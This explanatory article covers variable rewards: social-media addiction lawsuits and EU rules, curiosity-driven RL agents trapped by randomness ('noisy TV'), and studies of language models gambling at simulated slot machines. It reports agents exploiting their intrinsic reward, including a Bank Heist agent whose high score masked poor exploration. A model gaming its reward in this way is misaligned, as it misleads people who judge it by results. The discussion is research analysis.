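In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026). The judge also denied requests for a new trial (Sunil, *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit*, 2026). By mid-July both companies had appealed (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

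### What the verdict leaves open

The jurors had to decide whether K.G.M.'s compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her struggles and whether defective design had caused her distress, but they didn't have to explain how. They could have given the same answer if all the harm had come from comparing herself with filtered faces rather than from unpredictable likes. The verdict also concerned one person with a complicated history, so it can't show how often the same design harms others.

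Some psychologists think the word "addiction" is misleading here. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), which strongly criticises the lawsuits, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. She says the word may fit a small number of people who can't stop despite serious impairment, but not the vast majority of users.

Nesi also describes the wider disagreement over whether to recognise a diagnosis. Some researchers support one because compulsive users can lose control, have withdrawal-like symptoms and continue despite harm. Others reply that the research relies on people's own reports, that findings haven't been replicated, and that many heavy users show no clinical impairment unless they already had other problems.

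Allcott and colleagues estimate that addiction drives about a third of social media use, but they define addiction more broadly than Nesi does. They count any use that comes from habit and failed self-control, which could include someone watching videos for 15 minutes longer than planned. Nesi reserves the word for people whose lives have been seriously disrupted, so both could be right. Nesi argues that the narrower definition makes it easier to hold platforms to account because it keeps attention on the people they harm most.

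Elizabeth Nolan Brown also raised a legal worry in Reason, a libertarian magazine, arguing that lawyers could use the same approach against fast food companies and even religious groups. Allcott and colleagues favour considering regulation, but they too see telling addictive features from merely engaging ones as a key challenge. One possible way to distinguish them is to test for unpredictability, but this would work poorly if infinite scroll and low effort turn out to cause most of the harm.

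### Settlements and European rules

The next big trial began in August 2026 in Oakland, where California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of designing features that it knew induced compulsive use in young people. The judge planned to decide the case with an advisory jury. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company focused on how often and how long people used its products, even at the expense of their mental wellbeing.

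The trial ended without a verdict on 26 August. Meta agreed to pay $17 billion, about a month of its 2025 revenue, to settle claims by 47 states (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Under the proposed settlement, Meta will also set a hard cap on children's daily use, add pauses, stop push notifications during school hours on weekdays and limit features such as like counts.

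Most of these changes restrict when or how long children can use the apps, but the limits on like counts affect the reward itself. Hiding a count makes likes both less rewarding and less surprising, so even a clear fall in use afterwards wouldn't show which of the two caused it.

Another trial was due to start in Los Angeles in October, against Meta and Snap, the company behind Snapchat. CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial over social media* reports that two plaintiffs complained of endless scrolling and Snapstreaks. Law360's *Meta Settles With Mental Harm Plaintiff On Eve Of LA Trial* reports that Meta settled during jury selection, leaving Snap as the only defendant.

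A Snapstreak counts the days in a row on which two friends have sent each other pictures or videos. It is almost the opposite of a variable reward, because one more day always adds one to the count and a missed day always ends the streak. People come back to avoid losing the streak they have built up.

European Union regulators can act against addictive design without waiting for an injured user to sue. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In 2024 the European Commission opened a case over TikTok Lite, a version of TikTok that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos and let them exchange the points for rewards such as vouchers. TikTok agreed that August to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU permanently.

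In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against the main TikTok app, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations. The app's rewards are quite different from those in the TikTok Lite case, where points worked much like stamps on a loyalty card, because users can't tell what the next video will be. The Commission could pursue both cases because they concern how a platform handles risks to its users, whatever psychological mechanism produces those risks.

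## Curious artificial agents and the noisy television

Researchers have to work out from behaviour and brain scans which error signal keeps a person scrolling or playing, but they can choose the signal for an artificial agent themselves. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings, acts and learns from rewards, usually in a simulated maze or a video game. Some engineers reward their agents for surprise, and these agents can get stuck on a source of endless randomness, as expected of anything that seeks only prediction error.

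### Why engineers reward surprise

Most such agents learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and coming to favour the ones that earn the most reward. This method fails when rewards are too rare to find by chance. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built a simulated maze of nine rooms, started an agent in the room furthest from the goal, and rewarded it only for getting there. The agent never reached the goal in any trial, so it had no reward to learn from.

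One solution is intrinsic reward, which an agent computes for itself. The agent trains a world model, a program that predicts what the agent will observe next. In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using the model's mistakes as the reward. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

intrinsic reward = |predicted observation − actual observation|

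This is the unsigned error E from the opening section, applied to a whole image instead of a single number. Rooms that the agent knows well produce little error and new rooms produce a lot, so the agent keeps moving on. If it also has a task, the engineer adds the two rewards together:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The number β sets how much curiosity counts. With a curiosity bonus, Burda and colleagues' agents typically learned to reach the goal every time.

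Curiosity can produce competent play without any task reward. In 70% to 75% of 48 Atari video games, depending on the version of curiosity, agents trained on curiosity alone outscored one that pressed buttons at random. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. The pattern of missing bricks gets harder to predict as the game goes on, so the agent meets more surprises by staying alive than by losing its last life, which brings back the full wall it has seen many times. When curious agents controlled both sides of Pong, a simple tennis game, their rallies grew so long that they broke the software running the game.

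### A television with a channel button

Prediction error stops being a good guide when the surroundings contain something random. Burda and colleagues hadn't seen this problem in their games, so they created it by putting a television in the nine-room maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched to a random channel. A world model can learn what every wall looks like, but not which channel will come up next. With 30 equally likely channels, even a perfect model would still have log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of surprise each time the agent switched channels.

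They report that the television "drastically slows down learning", although agents that trained for long enough sometimes came to reach the goal consistently. These agents had a reward at the goal as well as curiosity, so an agent that happened to get there a few times would have had a reason to leave the television. The experiments generally used only three runs per method, so it is hard to say how often agents recover.

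With one version of curiosity in the experiment, the agent should have resisted the television. It learns what to pay attention to by working out from two successive images which action it took between them. It learns to ignore leaves blowing in the wind, because they don't help with this. But a new channel reveals that the agent has just pressed the button, so the agent learns to pay attention to the television's noise when it controls it.

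Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2023), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, found the same trap in a different maze with four markers to find. Without noise, a leading curiosity agent called BYOL-Explore reached all four. The researchers then made the "do nothing" action cover the next image with random pixels, and the agent chose that action endlessly. Noise that the agent couldn't control also hindered it. When blocks in the maze drifted at random, it rarely got past the first two markers.

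Ordinary games can contain such traps too. In Bank Heist, a player drives a getaway car through mazes, robs banks and drops dynamite to destroy police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, found that a curious agent repeatedly drove in and out of the mazes while dropping dynamite, because it could not predict the banks' locations or the explosions. This happened to earn a high score, because banks sometimes reappeared on top of the car. Anyone judging the agent by its score would have thought it was exploring well, even though it was seeing less and less of the maze.

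### The button and the lever

Like a slot machine's lever, the channel button takes little effort to press and immediately produces a result that the agent can't predict, and it never runs out of new results. The agent controls when each result comes but not what it is.

However, a gambler's wins are rare and irregular, while a curious agent gets a roughly similar reward from surprise at every press. The world model's error stays high, but the agent's reward prediction error shrinks as it learns how much reward the television brings. In that respect the television is more like the waiter's reliable £8 tip than a slot machine. The trapped agent has learned the television's value correctly, but its engineers chose the wrong thing to reward.

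Such an agent would get no extra reward for winning. Suppose it played Clark's 50p game and tried to predict which of the six pictures the right-hand reel would show. Every picture has a surprise of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, so a win, a near-miss and a full miss would be equally rewarding.

An agent that was also rewarded for money would weigh its curiosity reward against its losses. At a 10p stake, the game loses an average of 1.7p a play, so playing is better than doing nothing if β is more than about 0.65p per bit. At a £1 stake, β would have to exceed about 35p per bit. A high enough stake would therefore stop this agent from playing.

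### Rewarding progress instead

Schmidhuber suggested a second reward in 1991, based on how much the world model improves:

intrinsic reward = error before learning − error after learning

This is the learning progress described in the opening section, measured one step at a time. Pure noise should give the agent no reward, because the agent's average prediction error on it never falls.

That depends on how the agent measures progress. Suppose a world model predicts coin tosses, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and its current prediction is 0.5. The coin lands heads, so the error is 0.5. The model then moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards the result, to 0.55. If the agent tests the new prediction on the same toss, the error is 0.45, an apparent improvement of 0.05. Tails would have given the same improvement. But the average error on the next toss is still 0.5, because the model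 has learned nothing about the coin.

An agent that measures progress this way earns an average reward of 0.05 per toss forever. To earn nothing from the coin, it has to test each version of the model on tosses the model hasn't yet learned from.

### Progress in noisy mazes

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, designed a reward that meets this condition, called Learning Progress Monitoring. They drew on Ten and colleagues' finding that people track their own learning progress. Their agent has a world model and a second model that predicts how large the world model's error would have been before its latest update:

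intrinsic reward = expected log error of the previous model − log error of the current model

Because of the logarithms, halving the error always earns the agent the same amount. The agent calculates the current error on a new observation before the world model has trained on it, so the agent would earn nothing from the coin on average.

The researchers tested this reward in a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit. In one version, a wall displayed random pixels. In another, the agent saw a random photograph when it stood idle. The progress-seeking agent visited 1,434 places with the noisy wall and 1,340 with the photographs, more than any other agent tested. Without noise, it visited about 1,269, slightly fewer than the 1,276 visited by an agent rewarded for reaching places unlike those it had already seen.

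A second test used a simulated car in a valley. Hou and colleagues divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 regions and counted how many each agent visited. In the noisy version, an extra control froze the car and replaced the agent's observation with random numbers.

| What the agent is rewarded for | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
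| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement between several world models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Prediction error, with the filter described above | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

The noise severely impaired the error-seeking agent but barely slowed the progress-seeking one. The progress-seeker's lead over the disagreement-based agent under noise was much smaller and could easily be due to chance, because each figure averages five runs and the progress-seeker's results varied widely between runs. Without noise, four of its six rivals explored more than it did, so resistance to traps may come with less exploration when there are none.

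### When noise looks like progress

Bhaskara and Wang tested Schmidhuber's one-step reward on a 30-by-30 grid in which each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In the left half, each cell's pattern never changes, so an agent can learn it, while in the right half every visit produces a new random pattern. The agent starts on the random side of the boundary. After 35,000 steps, the researchers measured how well its world model predicted the learnable half. A model that has learned nothing and guesses halfway between black and white for every pixel has an error of about 7.07.

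| Reward | Time in the learnable half, late in training | Final error |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | About 0% | 7.11 |
| One-step progress | 32.2% | 2.94 |
| None (random moves) | 42.6% | 2.35 |
| Error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 70.9% | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 95.3% | 1.74 |

The agent rewarded for error stayed in the random half and ended up predicting the other half no better than an untrained model. The agent rewarded for one-step progress did much better, but still worse than moving at random in four of the five runs. It tested its model on the same pattern before and after each update, as in the coin example, so random cells seemed to bring progress too. Bhaskara and Wang observe that a single update could greatly reduce the error on any cell, learnable or not.

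They also replaced negative rewards with zero. An agent that counts apparent improvements but ignores apparent setbacks will find some progress in any noise, much as a learner who gives extra weight to good surprises overvalues gambles.

Random exploration doesn't necessarily beat progress-seeking in general. The grid has no walls and the learnable half is right next to the starting point, so random moves soon lead there. Bhaskara and Wang expect random exploration to do far worse in a maze with obstacles. Still, the result shows that a reward for progress can fail because of how the agent measures progress, even when the idea behind the reward is sound.

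### Subtracting the noise

Bhaskara and Wang's own solution is to estimate how much of the error is irreducible and reward only the rest:

intrinsic reward = current error − estimated irreducible error

A second small program, the critic, learns to predict how much error will remain in each cell after an update. This is easier than predicting the pattern itself, because the critic only has to learn how difficult a cell is. Its estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true figure after 400 steps. If the estimate is too low, the agent keeps returning to the cell, and the critic can correct the estimate on each visit.

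Mavor-Parker and colleagues had earlier used a similar idea. Their world model predicts the next image and how much error randomness is likely to cause in that prediction, and the agent subtracts this expected error from its reward. In Bank Heist, their agent escaped the trap and saw more of the maze, but it scored fewer points because it no longer benefited from the lucky banks. They warn that the model may not separate noise from ignorance accurately, especially in unfamiliar places. In Hou and colleagues' test with the car, the method covered only 33.0% of the regions when there was no noise and 13.2% when there was.

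Jarrett and colleagues explain their different approach with a bet on a hidden die. Someone who bets on six and loses couldn't have predicted the loss, but it makes sense once they know that the die showed a three. The failed prediction doesn't show that they misunderstand the game or would learn anything from another bet. After each outcome, the agent learns to extract the random part, gives it to the world model, and earns reward only for the error that remains in the model's prediction. When the maze included the action that produced random pixels, this agent explored it as well as it did without noise.

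Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, start from free energy, the measure Joffily and Coricelli used to describe feelings. They reward an agent for how much an observation changes its beliefs about the hidden state of the world, and report that these agents resist traps that hinder agents rewarded for prediction error. An engineer can replace one reward with another and rerun the experiment, an option a gambler on a losing streak doesn't have.

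### A lesson that never ends

A progress-seeker that measures its progress properly will leave a random television, but another kind of screen could keep it watching. Suppose the screen shows coloured shapes in an order the agent can learn, and the order changes as soon as the agent has learned it. Knowing the order has no other use. With each new order, the world model's error falls from 1 to 0.1 over 100 steps and then jumps back to 1.

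The agent's reward depends on whether it counts the jump in error when the screen changes. If it tests the model on the same data before and after each update, it measures only the improvements, because the jump happens between updates. If it instead compares its latest error with the one just before, the jump reduces its reward.

| How the agent measures progress | While it learns | When the order changes | Total per cycle |
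|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, before and after each update | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Latest error compared with the previous one | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

With the first method, the agent earns a total reward of 90 over 10,000 steps but predicts the screen no better than when it started. If it learned something useful with the same fall in error, it would earn 0.9 once. With the second method, the gains and losses cancel, as they did for a person whose feelings follow the rise and fall of uncertainty during a spin.

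Subtracting irreducible noise wouldn't solve this problem, because the agent can learn each order. The screen is more like a game that changes its rules every season than like a slot machine, since players always have something new to learn but gain nothing from learning it.

Hou and colleagues' reward should count the jump in error when the order changes. The second model still predicts a small error, but the actual error is large, so the reward turns negative. In their logarithmic units, the agent would gain 2.3 while learning and lose 2.3 at the change. Replacing negative rewards with zero, as Bhaskara and Wang did, would remove the loss, and the agent would again gain net reward from the screen. An agent might also avoid the loss by leaving before the order changed and returning once it had forgotten how well it used to predict the screen.

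Counting the jump means that the agent loses reward when it discovers that the rules of something important have changed. It can earn the same amount back by learning the new rules, but if later rewards count for less than immediate ones, it would get more reward by never looking.

### Rewards that cancel around a loop

Engineers have long known that agents will go round in circles if each lap earns a bonus. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that one kind of bonus avoids the problem. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024), in *BAMDP Shaping*, extend their result to rewards for curiosity. The method, potential-based reward shaping, gives every state a number called its potential, Φ, such as how close it is to the goal. The agent earns the change in potential:

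bonus = γ × Φ(new state) − Φ(old state)

The discount factor, γ, is usually slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and an agent walks in a loop through places with potentials of 2, 5, 3 and 2 again. Its bonuses are +3, −2 and −1, which add up to zero, so it gains no bonus overall from going round the loop. With γ below 1, the discounted bonuses over an endless run add up to minus the starting potential, whatever the agent does. Because that total doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour, the bonuses can guide the agent while it learns without changing which behaviour is best.

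The changing screen fits this scheme if the potential is minus the current error. The drop from the previous error to the current one is then the change in potential, so a full cycle earns no net reward. Testing the model on the same data before and after each update rewards the drop in error from learning but doesn't subtract the rise when the screen changes, so a full cycle can earn a reward.

The cancellation works only if the agent completes the loop. Engineers often train agents in short episodes and judge each one separately. If an episode ended just before the order changed, the agent would keep its 0.9, and the loss would fall in the next episode, when the agent could no longer avoid it. Lidayan and colleagues prove that the bonus eventually stops distorting behaviour if the potential has a ceiling and never falls. An agent's best accuracy so far is one such potential, and with it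 the agent earns a bonus only when it beats its own record.

They tried this on a small version of the noisy television problem, with eight positions in a row. The only task reward was at the far end, and near the start the agent could "watch TV", which moved it at random between two neighbouring positions. With a strong enough reward for prediction error, the agent reliably settled on watching TV and earned almost no task reward. The researchers then replaced the prediction-error reward with two potential-based bonuses, one for reaching unfamiliar positions and one for beating its best accuracy on a fixed set of examples. The agent then found the task reward sooner than it did without any bonus, and didn't get stuck watching TV.

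A fixed set of examples should also stop the agent from continuing to earn bonuses from the changing screen. Once the agent has learned the first order, learning another doesn't improve its record on the old examples. But Lidayan and colleagues suggest replacing the examples from time to time so that the agent keeps exploring. Restarting the record with each new set can let the agent earn a bonus from the changing screen again, while keeping the old record may leave too small a bonus for useful new learning to be worth the effort.

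### Which gamblers' traps have caught agents?

In the test proposed in the opening section, a game's payouts become regular but keep the same average, and an error-seeker should lose interest. Bhaskara and Wang's grid is a close equivalent of this test, with fixed patterns on one side and random ones on the other. The agent rewarded for error had abandoned the fixed side almost completely by step 15,000. Pigeons and people have never shown such a pure preference for unpredictability, which is another reason to doubt that they seek error for its own sake.

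Something like a loss disguised as a win has also occurred in artificial agents. In Lidayan and colleagues' miniature television, the agent's total reward was high even though its task reward was close to zero. Curiosity made up the difference, much as lights and chimes make a gambler's loss seem like a win. But the agent was not mistaken about its total reward, whereas a player who takes a disguised loss for a win has misjudged the result.

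The one-step progress reward resembles a gambler's illusion of skill because both make random results look like improvement, but the causes differ. The agent checks its prediction against a result it has already learned from, while a player encouraged by a near-miss mistakes a close result for a sign of ability. An experiment on one therefore does not test the other.

The formulas also predict that the agent would be indifferent between wins and near-misses, that a certain stake would drive it away, and that the changing screen would keep it watching. These experiments did not test those predictions.

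The formulas also predict that if the television froze on a single picture, the world model would soon learn the picture and the agent's estimate of the television's worth would then decline. In Bhaskara and Wang's agents, this estimate moves 5% of the way towards each new reward, so without further surprise it would halve about every 14 visits. If the television had changed channel on only one press in six before it froze, the agent would start from a lower estimate and leave sooner, as under the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Animals and people, however, persist longer after rarer rewards.

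To persist longer after rarer surprises, an agent would need something more than a running estimate of reward, such as a way to infer whether the television had really stopped. Bhaskara and Wang ran all their experiments on one laptop, so checking this would take little computing power.

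## Language models at a simulated slot machine

The curious agents in the previous section learned from every press of the button. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, does most of its learning before anyone uses it. Training adjusts billions of numbers called weights, but these stay fixed while the model plays a game, so no reward prediction error updates them. Even so, some language models keep betting on a losing slot machine until they have no money left.

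In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025) first described this in four models. In the third version, from November 2026, they covered six models, added two games and tested several simpler explanations.

### Six models with $100 each

The model starts each game with $100. Every round, it reads a prompt showing its balance and recent results, then bets or stops. A bet wins 30% of the time and pays three times the stake, so each dollar bet returns 90 cents on average.

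Every bet is $10 in half of the games, and in the other half the model can bet anything from $5 to its whole balance. The researchers also added up to five things to the prompt, which made 32 possible prompts: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint about hidden patterns, the size of the payout and the chance of winning. Each model played 50 games with each combination of prompt and betting rule, for a total of 3,200 games.

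| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, chosen bets | Average rounds, $10 bets | Average rounds, chosen bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | 1.8 | 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | 2.6 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 5.8 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | 5.2 | 27.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 9.0 | 28.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | 3.8 | 7.7 |

All six are small or cheap models from 2024 or the first half of 2025, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

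The results for the four commercial models are the same in the 2025 and 2026 versions, but Llama's are very different. In the 2025 version, Llama went bankrupt in 211 of 6,400 games, or about 3%. The printed prompts also differ. The 2025 prompt tells the model to double the money to $200, while the 2026 prompt tells it to choose its own target. The later wording fits the replies better, since GPT-4o-mini picked a target of $400 in one of them.

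### Bankruptcy without bias

A player with no bias can still go broke more often when free to choose the bet. Suppose four players each stake a total of $100 on this machine and then stop. Each loses $10 on average and ends up with nothing only if every bet loses.

| Size of each bet | Number of bets | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 10 | 2.8% |
| $20 | 5 | 16.8% |
| $50 | 2 | 49% |
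| $100 | 1 | 70% |

The $10 rule also limited how fast a model could lose money. Losing $100 at $10 a round takes at least ten rounds, and five of the six models stopped after fewer than six rounds on average. Even a model that picked its bets at random would probably have gone bankrupt more often without the rule.

To deal with this, Lee and colleagues gave both groups the same maximum. One group had to bet a fixed amount, and the other could bet anything up to that amount. They tried limits of $10, $30, $50 and $70 on three commercial models, using the prompt with all five additions. The group that chose its bets went bankrupt more often in all 12 comparisons, and in ten of them the gap was too large to put down to chance. These are the results at $70:

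| Model | Bankrupt, fixed $70 | Bankrupt, up to $70 | Average chosen bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 40% | $20.80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 2% | 56% | $26.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 20% | 62% | $47.90 |

Larger bets can't fully explain the bankruptcies, because the models that went bankrupt more often made smaller bets. But the effect depended on the prompt. With none of the five additions to the prompt, the two GPT models never went bankrupt under either rule. Gemini went bankrupt more often with chosen bets at two of the limits and less often at the other two.

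The models also played longer when they chose their bets. GPT-4o-mini refused to place even one $70 bet in 64% of its games, but it always played when it could bet less. Gemini played every game under both rules, but it averaged 5.9 rounds and $282 in total stakes when it chose its bets, compared with 2.9 rounds and $188 when it didn't. When the researchers counted only bankruptcies within the first $100 of stakes, the gaps between the two rules shrank to between 4 and 14 percentage points. Each of those gaps could be due to chance, although all were in the same direction.

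A further experiment on Llama separated the freedom to choose a bet from the freedom to change it.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed $70 bet | 2% | 18% | 1.0 |
| Model chooses one bet size, up to $70, for the whole game | 5% | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model chooses again each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model chooses again each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 |

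Choosing once made little difference, which counts somewhat against the idea that choosing itself creates an illusion of control. Llama went bankrupt because it kept playing, and anyone who plays a losing game for long enough will go broke. A player who loses a fixed $70 bet has good reason to stop, since the next bet would take the remaining $30, but a player who can switch to $5 bets doesn't face that decision. The controls rule out bigger bets as the explanation, but not longer play. Having both groups play the same number of rounds would show whether the way models size their bets is itself harmful.

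### Playing towards a target

Telling models to set a target also made them take more risks. In one comparison on the slot machine, Gemma chose to stop in 64% of its decisions without the instruction and in 6% with it.

Lee and colleagues studied targets more closely in an investment game. Each round, a model could stop and keep its money or choose one of three risky investments. For Llama and Gemma, the investments all lost 10% on average and differed only in how widely the results varied. Switching to the riskiest investment therefore did not lower a model's expected return.

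| Model | Bankrupt without a target | Bankrupt with a target |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.9% | 33.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10.6% | 10.9% |

The effect was large in the commercial models, small in Llama and absent in Gemma. Llama and Gemma are the two models for which the published design confirms that the investments were equally bad. Llama chose the riskiest investment 28% of the time when it had a target and 21% when it did not.

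Simply following a target could explain much of this. Suppose a model sets a target of doubling its $100 and plays until it either succeeds or goes broke. If it succeeds with probability p, it finishes with an average of $200 × p. In a losing game that average is less than $100, so p must be below one half. The model would therefore go bankrupt more than half the time, even if it calculated the odds correctly.

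Obedience is a less natural explanation for why models raised their targets during play. By a strict count, the commercial models raised them in 37% of games when the target instruction was the only addition to the prompt. However, the slot machine prompt repeats this instruction before every bet. If the investment prompt did the same, the repetition may have led the models to think of a new target.

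### Chasing wins and losses

In the 2025 version, Lee and colleagues measured how the four commercial models reacted to streaks. The models raised their next bet 14.5% of the time after a single win and 22% of the time after five wins in a row. After losses, they raised it 7% to 10% of the time. They also kept playing slightly more often after wins (81% to 89%) than after losses (76% to 80%).

Lee and colleagues call this win chasing and compare it to the behaviour of human gamblers. But a player who always bets a tenth of their balance would produce some of the same pattern without chasing wins, because their bet rises whenever their balance does. If they bet $10 from a balance of $100 and win, they have $120 and bet $12 next. If they lose, they have $90 and bet $9.

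The researchers also combined three measures into an "irrationality index": the average share of its balance that a model bet, how often it raised its bet after a loss, and how often it bet at least half its balance. Prompts that scored higher on the index led to more bankruptcies, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.93. These correlations are weak evidence of irrationality, because two of the three measures concern large bets, which lead to bankruptcy by simple arithmetic.

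The models' written explanations look more like gambling. Five of the six models wrote about winning back losses more often when they could choose their bets. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, wrote that "even occasional wins can quickly recover losses".

### Editing the model's internal state

As a language model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second program that translates these numbers into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for something recognisable.

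In 2025 Lee and colleagues applied this method to Llama. They found 3,365 features that differed between games that ended in bankruptcy and games that Llama chose to stop. They then replaced the values of some features with the average from one group or the other. In risky situations, averages from the games Llama chose to stop made it stop about 28 percentage points more often, and averages from the bankruptcy games raised the bankruptcy rate by about 12 points.

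The 2026 version gives features a smaller role, though they still help predict risky betting. In Gemma's slot machine games, the record of play explained 14% of the variation in a measure of risk, and adding the features raised this to 20%. But when the researchers pushed the model's internal state in the direction the features indicated, its bets didn't change. The researchers didn't repeat the 2025 test exactly, but this result weakens the earlier claim that features control gambling.

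A direction based on bet size worked better. The researchers averaged the internal states that came before unusually large bets and subtracted the average for unusually small ones, after adjusting for the balance and the round number. Deleting this direction cut Gemma's average bet from 6.6% of its balance to 2.8%, and Llama's from 21.1% to 15.9%. Adding it raised their bets more than adding random directions did.

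This is good evidence that the direction helps determine bet size, but not that the model has a craving. Any model that names a bet has to compute it somehow, and one that bet sensibly would presumably have a similar direction. The researchers also tested whether directions from one game would change Gemma's behaviour in another. Seven of ten combinations worked as predicted, but the pass mark they had set in advance was eight.

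### Addiction, imitation or bad reasoning?

Lee and colleagues concluded in 2025 that AI systems had developed "human-like addiction mechanisms at the neural level" and were not just copying surface behaviour. They argue that the models have absorbed human biases such as loss chasing, and that giving the models more freedom brings these biases out.

"Addiction" seems the wrong word for this behavior. The models started each game with no memory of the last one and had no living expenses, and nobody tested whether they would choose the slot machine over another activity.

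This behavior may simply reflect that language models continue text plausibly, and a plausible story about a casino often includes someone trying to win back their losses. The prompts also encouraged risk. When four of the models chose their own bets, their bankruptcy rate rose from 11.5% with none of the five prompt additions to 59% with all five.

Other experiments show how readily models follow such cues. In *Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (Dubedy, 2026), GPT-4.1 played simulated slot machines as a rich, middle-income or poor person. The "poor" player lasted an average of 37.4 of 50 possible rounds, and the "rich" player 1.1. Dubedy links this difference to a theory of how people treat losses, but the prompts had told the poor player to take "calculated risks" and the rich one to "avoid unnecessary risk". The model's labels for its own emotions did not reliably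 match how it played. On one machine, the poor player described itself as cautious while following a risk-seeking strategy 302 times.

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, described a made-up experiment on coin-toss bets to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B. The models avoided losses when the participants had, and accepted more bets when the participants had sought gains. The number of participants, 43 or 10,583, made no difference. Lee and colleagues put an example of either cautious or escalating play in the prompt, but only Gemini clearly followed it. Llama went bankrupt in about 82% of games where it chose its bets, whichever example it saw. An error in the balances had also made the escalating player look more successful than it should have.

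The models may also have reasoned badly. Among prompts with the same number of additions, those that gave both the payout and the chance of winning lowered the bankruptcy rate by only 5 to 8 percentage points. Telling the models that the game loses money and that stopping at once is best had a much larger effect. With bets of up to $70, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell from 32% to 2%, Gemma's from 15% to zero and Llama's from 82% to 47%. The models may not have worked out from the payout and the odds that they should stop, or they may just have obeyed what sounded like advice to stop.

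### Learning without changing weights

A model with fixed weights can still use results from earlier in a prompt to make better choices later in it, which researchers call in-context learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama 3 70B a simple game in which it had to find the best pair of choices by trial and error. One of the model's internal features rose and fell with reward prediction error, and the model played worse when the researchers switched that feature off. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) reports "dopamine neurons" that respond when a new paragraph makes a model more or less likely to reach the right answer.

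A signal like reward prediction error could therefore affect a model's bets during a game. That seems less likely for the 8-billion-parameter Llama model that often went bankrupt, because a Llama of that size did no better than chance in Demircan and colleagues' game. Dubedy also found that GPT-4.1's estimates of risk hardly changed over a session.

A model that did learn this way could easily misjudge the machine because, according to the 2025 version, the prompt listed only the last five results. If every bet is the same size, two wins in five rounds make the machine look profitable, and at least two wins occur in 47% of five-round sets. A model that relied on this list would keep losing earlier evidence that the game is unprofitable.

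Two changes to the game would help separate these explanations. Researchers could describe it without gambling words, for example as a pump that sometimes triples the water someone puts into it. They could also hide the earlier results. Both versions should leave out the target instruction, so that obedience doesn't affect the comparison.

| Change | If models imitate gamblers | If models reason badly about odds | If models learn from results in the prompt |
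|---|---|---|---|
| No gambling words | Risky betting fades | Risky betting continues | Risky betting continues |
| No earlier results | Risky betting continues | Risky betting continues | Risky betting fades |

If Lee and colleagues are right that models have absorbed a general bias, the models should also chase wins and losses with the pump. The investment game had no casino setting, and targets still increased bankruptcies among the commercial models. But models could have learned that behavior from writing about reckless investors, so the pump would be a better test.

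### Would newer models do the same?

In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four OpenAI models a text version of Rutledge's gambling task. The later models gambled more, and the latest, GPT-4.1, gambled about as often as 747 human volunteers. The models also rated their happiness, and reward prediction errors affected their ratings about as much as they affected people's. This doesn't show that the models felt anything, since their training text presumably includes many descriptions of people feeling happier after a lucky win.

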